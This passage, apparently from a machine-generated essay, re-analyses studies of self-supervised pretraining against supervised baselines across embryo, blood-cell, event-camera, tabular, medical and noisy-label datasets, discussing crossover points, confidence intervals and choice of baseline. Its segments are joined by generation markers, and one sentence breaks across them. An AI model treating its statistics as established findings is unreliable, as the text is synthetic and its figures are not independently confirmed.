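2. Interpolate between those two points on a logarithmic scale of label counts. The difference falls by 7.9 points in all and reaches zero 69% of the way along, which gives 38% of the labels, or about 1,270 embryos.
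3. Repeat this for each learning rate. The five answers run from 33% to 48%.
4. Work out how uncertain each difference is because the test set is finite. If a share q of the N test images is classified correctly by exactly one of the two networks, the standard error is about √(q/N). The study doesn't report q. With q = 15% and N = 781, the standard error is 1.4 points and the 95% margin is 2.7.
5. Keep every label count at which the difference is within that margin of zero. Interpolating again, this runs from about 27% to 80% of the labels, or roughly 930 to 2,700 embryos.

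The upper limit is much looser than the lower one because the pretrained model's advantage, roughly σ²(d − r)/n − b, changes quickly when n is small and then flattens towards −b. If b is smaller than the test noise, the data give no upper limit.

Even 27% to 80% is too narrow, because the table comes from one draw of the subsets and one pretraining run, and so doesn't show how much either matters. With several of each, a bootstrap can account for both. It resamples the subsets and the pretraining runs with replacement, recomputes the crossover, and takes the middle 95% of a thousand repetitions. Repetitions with no change of sign should count as crossovers beyond the end of the sweep, since dropping them would make the interval too narrow.

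A large approximation error would explain why this network falls behind. With all the labels, a linear probe on its frozen features reached 53.9%, compared with 86.4% for the features learned from embryos. Fine-tuning can correct much of this error, but the first ten layers stayed frozen in every pretrained network, while the scratch network had no frozen layers.

### Where the supervised baseline breaks down

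Yamachui Sitcheu and colleagues also tested red blood cells in eight classes, most of them defined by shape. With 1% of the labels, the best supervised network still had a macro F1 of 79.5%. Supervised learning collapsed only at 0.1% of the labels, when the score fell to 43.7%. On the immune cells it had already collapsed at 1%, with a best score of 37.1%.

Supervised learning failed on both collections at around 40 labels, or a handful per class. That is 1% of the immune-cell collection (37 cells) but only 0.1% of the red-cell one (43 cells), where 1% is about 430 cells. Studies should report label counts, since the estimation error depends on them.

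A linear probe on the best frozen features of red cells beat the best supervised network by 11.2 points with 43 labels and by 4.3 points with about 430. With all the labels, it was 1.2 points behind. The probe's approximation error therefore appears small, and supervised learning appears to overtake it somewhere above 430 labels. However, the comparison favours pretraining because it takes the best of many pretrained models but only the best of eight supervised ones.

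The study's headline gains are much larger. With 1% of the red-cell labels, the best pretrained network beat its baseline by 45.9 points after fine-tuning. That baseline was the supervised network that did best with all the labels, but it did badly with few. It must have scored 54.1% or less, since no score can exceed 100%. Another supervised network scored 79.5%, so at least 25 of the 45.9 points come from the choice of baseline.

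A fine-tuned network matched the full-label baseline with 5% of the red-cell labels (92.3% against 92.2%). Pretraining may have replaced far fewer than the other 95%, because the supervised network's score may have levelled off long before it had all the labels. Newell and Deng ask the right question, which is how many labels the supervised network would need to reach the same score.

On the immune cells with every label, the best linear probe on frozen features was slightly behind the best supervised network, but the fine-tuned version of the same pretrained network scored 93.0%, 3.7 points ahead of the supervised network. Varying the number of labels would therefore have shown a crossover with frozen features but none in the available range with fine-tuned features.

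The effect of starting weights also differed between the two collections. When self-supervised pretraining began from ImageNet weights instead of random ones, the median linear-probe score rose by 22.5 points on red cells but fell by 2.0 on immune cells. One possible reason is that features learned from everyday photographs already distinguish outlines, which define most of the red-cell classes, while the immune-cell classes depend on where fluorescent markers sit. If so, b would be small for one label and large for the other. The immune-cell collection also has more than ten times as many unlabelled images, so the starting weights may matter less there.

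### Gains that peak later

Event cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, and their recordings are hard for people to label. In *EventCLR*, Vaillant, Carlier and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on such recordings with a SimCLR-style method, fine-tuned it, and compared it with the same network trained from scratch. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, for three numbers of labels per class.

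| Dataset | Classes | 1 label | 10 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST (digits) | 10 | 39.3 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| DVS-Gesture (hand and arm gestures) | 11 | 15.1 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| N-Caltech101 (objects) | 101 | 13.4 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR10-DVS (objects) | 10 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| N-Cars (car or background) | 2 | 6.1 | 18.8 | 9.0 |

On the first three datasets the gain shrinks steadily as the number of labels grows, but on the last two it peaks at ten labels per class. The rough formula predicts a steady decline because its supervised error grows without limit as n shrinks, whereas real classifiers don't do much worse than guessing. With one label per class on N-Cars, the scratch network scored 54.8% and the pretrained one 60.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The pretrained network can gain an advantage only when it has enough labels to estimate its few directions. More redundancy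 would delay that point, which might be why these two datasets peak later.

Frozen features again did worse than fine-tuned ones. On N-Caltech101 and DVS-Gesture, a linear probe did worse than the network trained from scratch from ten labels per class onwards, as it would if the features had a large b. The features were not strictly frozen, since some normalisation statistics kept updating. DVS-Gesture has only 1,077 training recordings, so a lack of unlabelled data could explain the result there. At ten and 50 labels per class on DVS-Gesture, pretraining on 10,000 to 15,000 recordings from other datasets did about as well as pretraining on DVS-Gesture itself.

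Vaillant and colleagues varied the amount of unlabelled data on N-MNIST. Raising it from 10,000 to 60,000 recordings increased accuracy from 92.1% to 94.1% with ten labels per class, and from 96.8% to 97.6% with 50. With 50 labels per class, the error rate therefore fell by a quarter, from 3.2% to 2.4%. If all of the error came from imperfect pretraining and fell in inverse proportion to the number of unlabelled recordings, it would have dropped to about 0.5%. Classification error need not scale the way squared error does, but most of the remaining error probably had other causes.

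They chose the training epoch by test accuracy for all methods. They argue that this keeps the comparison even, but picking the best epoch favours methods whose test accuracy fluctuates more, so it could help either side.

### A gain too small to detect

Tables of numbers and categories are a harder case for pretraining. *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?* (Mazrouei, 2026) uses 14 public classification tasks, such as thyroid disease, credit approval and spam. Pretraining hides about 30% of the entries in each row and trains the model to predict them from the rest. The paper measures performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, averaged over classes if there are more than two.

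Mazrouei published the scores for every task, so the paired differences are easy to compute. The intervals below treat the 14 tasks as a sample of possible tasks and use the t distribution.

| Labels | Mean gain in AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.005 | −0.020 to +0.031 |
| 5% | +0.007 | −0.010 to +0.025 |
| 10% | +0.006 | −0.006 to +0.018 |
| 20% | −0.003 | −0.010 to +0.004 |

Interpolating between 10% and 20% puts the crossover at about 16% of the labels, but this estimate can't be relied on because every interval includes zero. The crossover could be anywhere in the sweep or outside it, or there might be none. Mazrouei used a signed-rank test, which depends less on extreme values, and got p = 0.63 at both 5% and 10%. After correction for the four main tests, p = 1. Most of the gain at 5% comes from one task, on steel annealing, and without it the mean gain falls from 0.0074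 to 0.0012. If the true gain were 0.0074 and tasks varied as much as these do, detecting it reliably would take about 130 tasks.

The main results also come from a single pretraining run per task. Mazrouei repeated the pretraining three times on four tasks, and the AUC varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.015, about as large as the gain. Removing part of the pretraining loss seemed to help with one seed, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero when averaged over three.

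The theory would predict little gain here for several reasons. These tables have between eight and 77 columns, so the supervised learner has few directions to estimate and pretraining can't reduce that number by much. Masked prediction also doesn't train the network to encode a column unrelated to the rest, even if that column determines the label. Several of the tasks have fewer than 1,000 training rows, which provide little unlabelled data, and eight of them got only 50 to 150 pretraining steps.

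A baseline outside deep learning is also useful here. With 10% of the labels, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a mean AUC of 0.902, compared with 0.895 for the pretrained network and 0.890 for the network trained from scratch. The random forest used only one draw of the labels, so its lead is uncertain, but comparing only the two networks would not have shown it.

### What the supervised network starts from

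Medical imaging studies usually start from ImageNet weights. Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared eight self-supervised methods on 11 medical image datasets. With random starting weights instead, self-supervised pretraining beat supervised learning on seven of the 11. If each were equally likely to win on any dataset, self-supervised pretraining would win on seven or more 27% of the time.

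Starting self-supervised pretraining from supervised ImageNet weights consistently beat starting it from random ones, especially with 1% or 10% of the labels. Self-supervised ImageNet weights did about as well as supervised ones. A paired t-test over 44 pairs (four methods on 11 datasets) gave p = 0.25, which is weak evidence that the two are equal. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.19 to 0.70 standard deviations, and the real uncertainty is larger because pairs from the same dataset are not independent. If the two are equal, further pretraining on the medical images may replace most of what differed between them, or both may preserve the same edges and textures, which would give them a similar b.

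The choice of baseline can make almost the whole gain appear or disappear. Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, fine-tuned networks on 75,312 labelled chest X-rays to detect 14 findings. The average AUCs were:

| Network | Starting point | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Random weights | 0.648 |
| Small transformer | ImageNet weights | 0.778 |
| Small transformer | Self-supervised on the same kind of X-rays | 0.802 |
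| Small transformer | Self-supervised on retina scans | 0.774 |
| Small transformer | Self-supervised on chest CT scans | 0.757 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet weights | 0.803 |

A transformer pretrained on X-rays scores 0.154 higher than one with random weights, 0.024 higher than one with ImageNet weights, and no higher than a ResNet50 with ImageNet weights. Starting the X-ray pretraining from ImageNet weights raises its score to 0.811, slightly ahead of the ResNet50. Pretraining on retina or CT scans was no better than downloading ImageNet weights, although it used just as many images. More unlabelled data doesn't help if the resulting features leave out what distinguishes the findings, which would be a failure of the rank condition. Krones used all the labels throughout, so we can't tell from this study at what number of labels one method overtakes the other.

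The crossover formula also implies that more label noise favours pretraining, which can be tested by varying the noise. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) replaced a growing share of CIFAR-10's training labels with wrong ones. They compared three starting points, training from each for ten passes over the labelled images.

| Wrong labels | Random weights | ImageNet weights | SimCLR on the same images |
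|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

SimCLR's gain over random weights grows from 5 points to 30, as the formula suggests. SimCLR is slightly worse than ImageNet weights with clean labels and overtakes them only when about 40% of the labels are wrong. The experiment does not isolate the effect of σ², because a flexible network can also memorise wrong labels, and Szczecina and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network instead of fitting a probe. With longer supervised training, the networks that started from random weights memorised the wrong labels and their test accuracy fell sharply.
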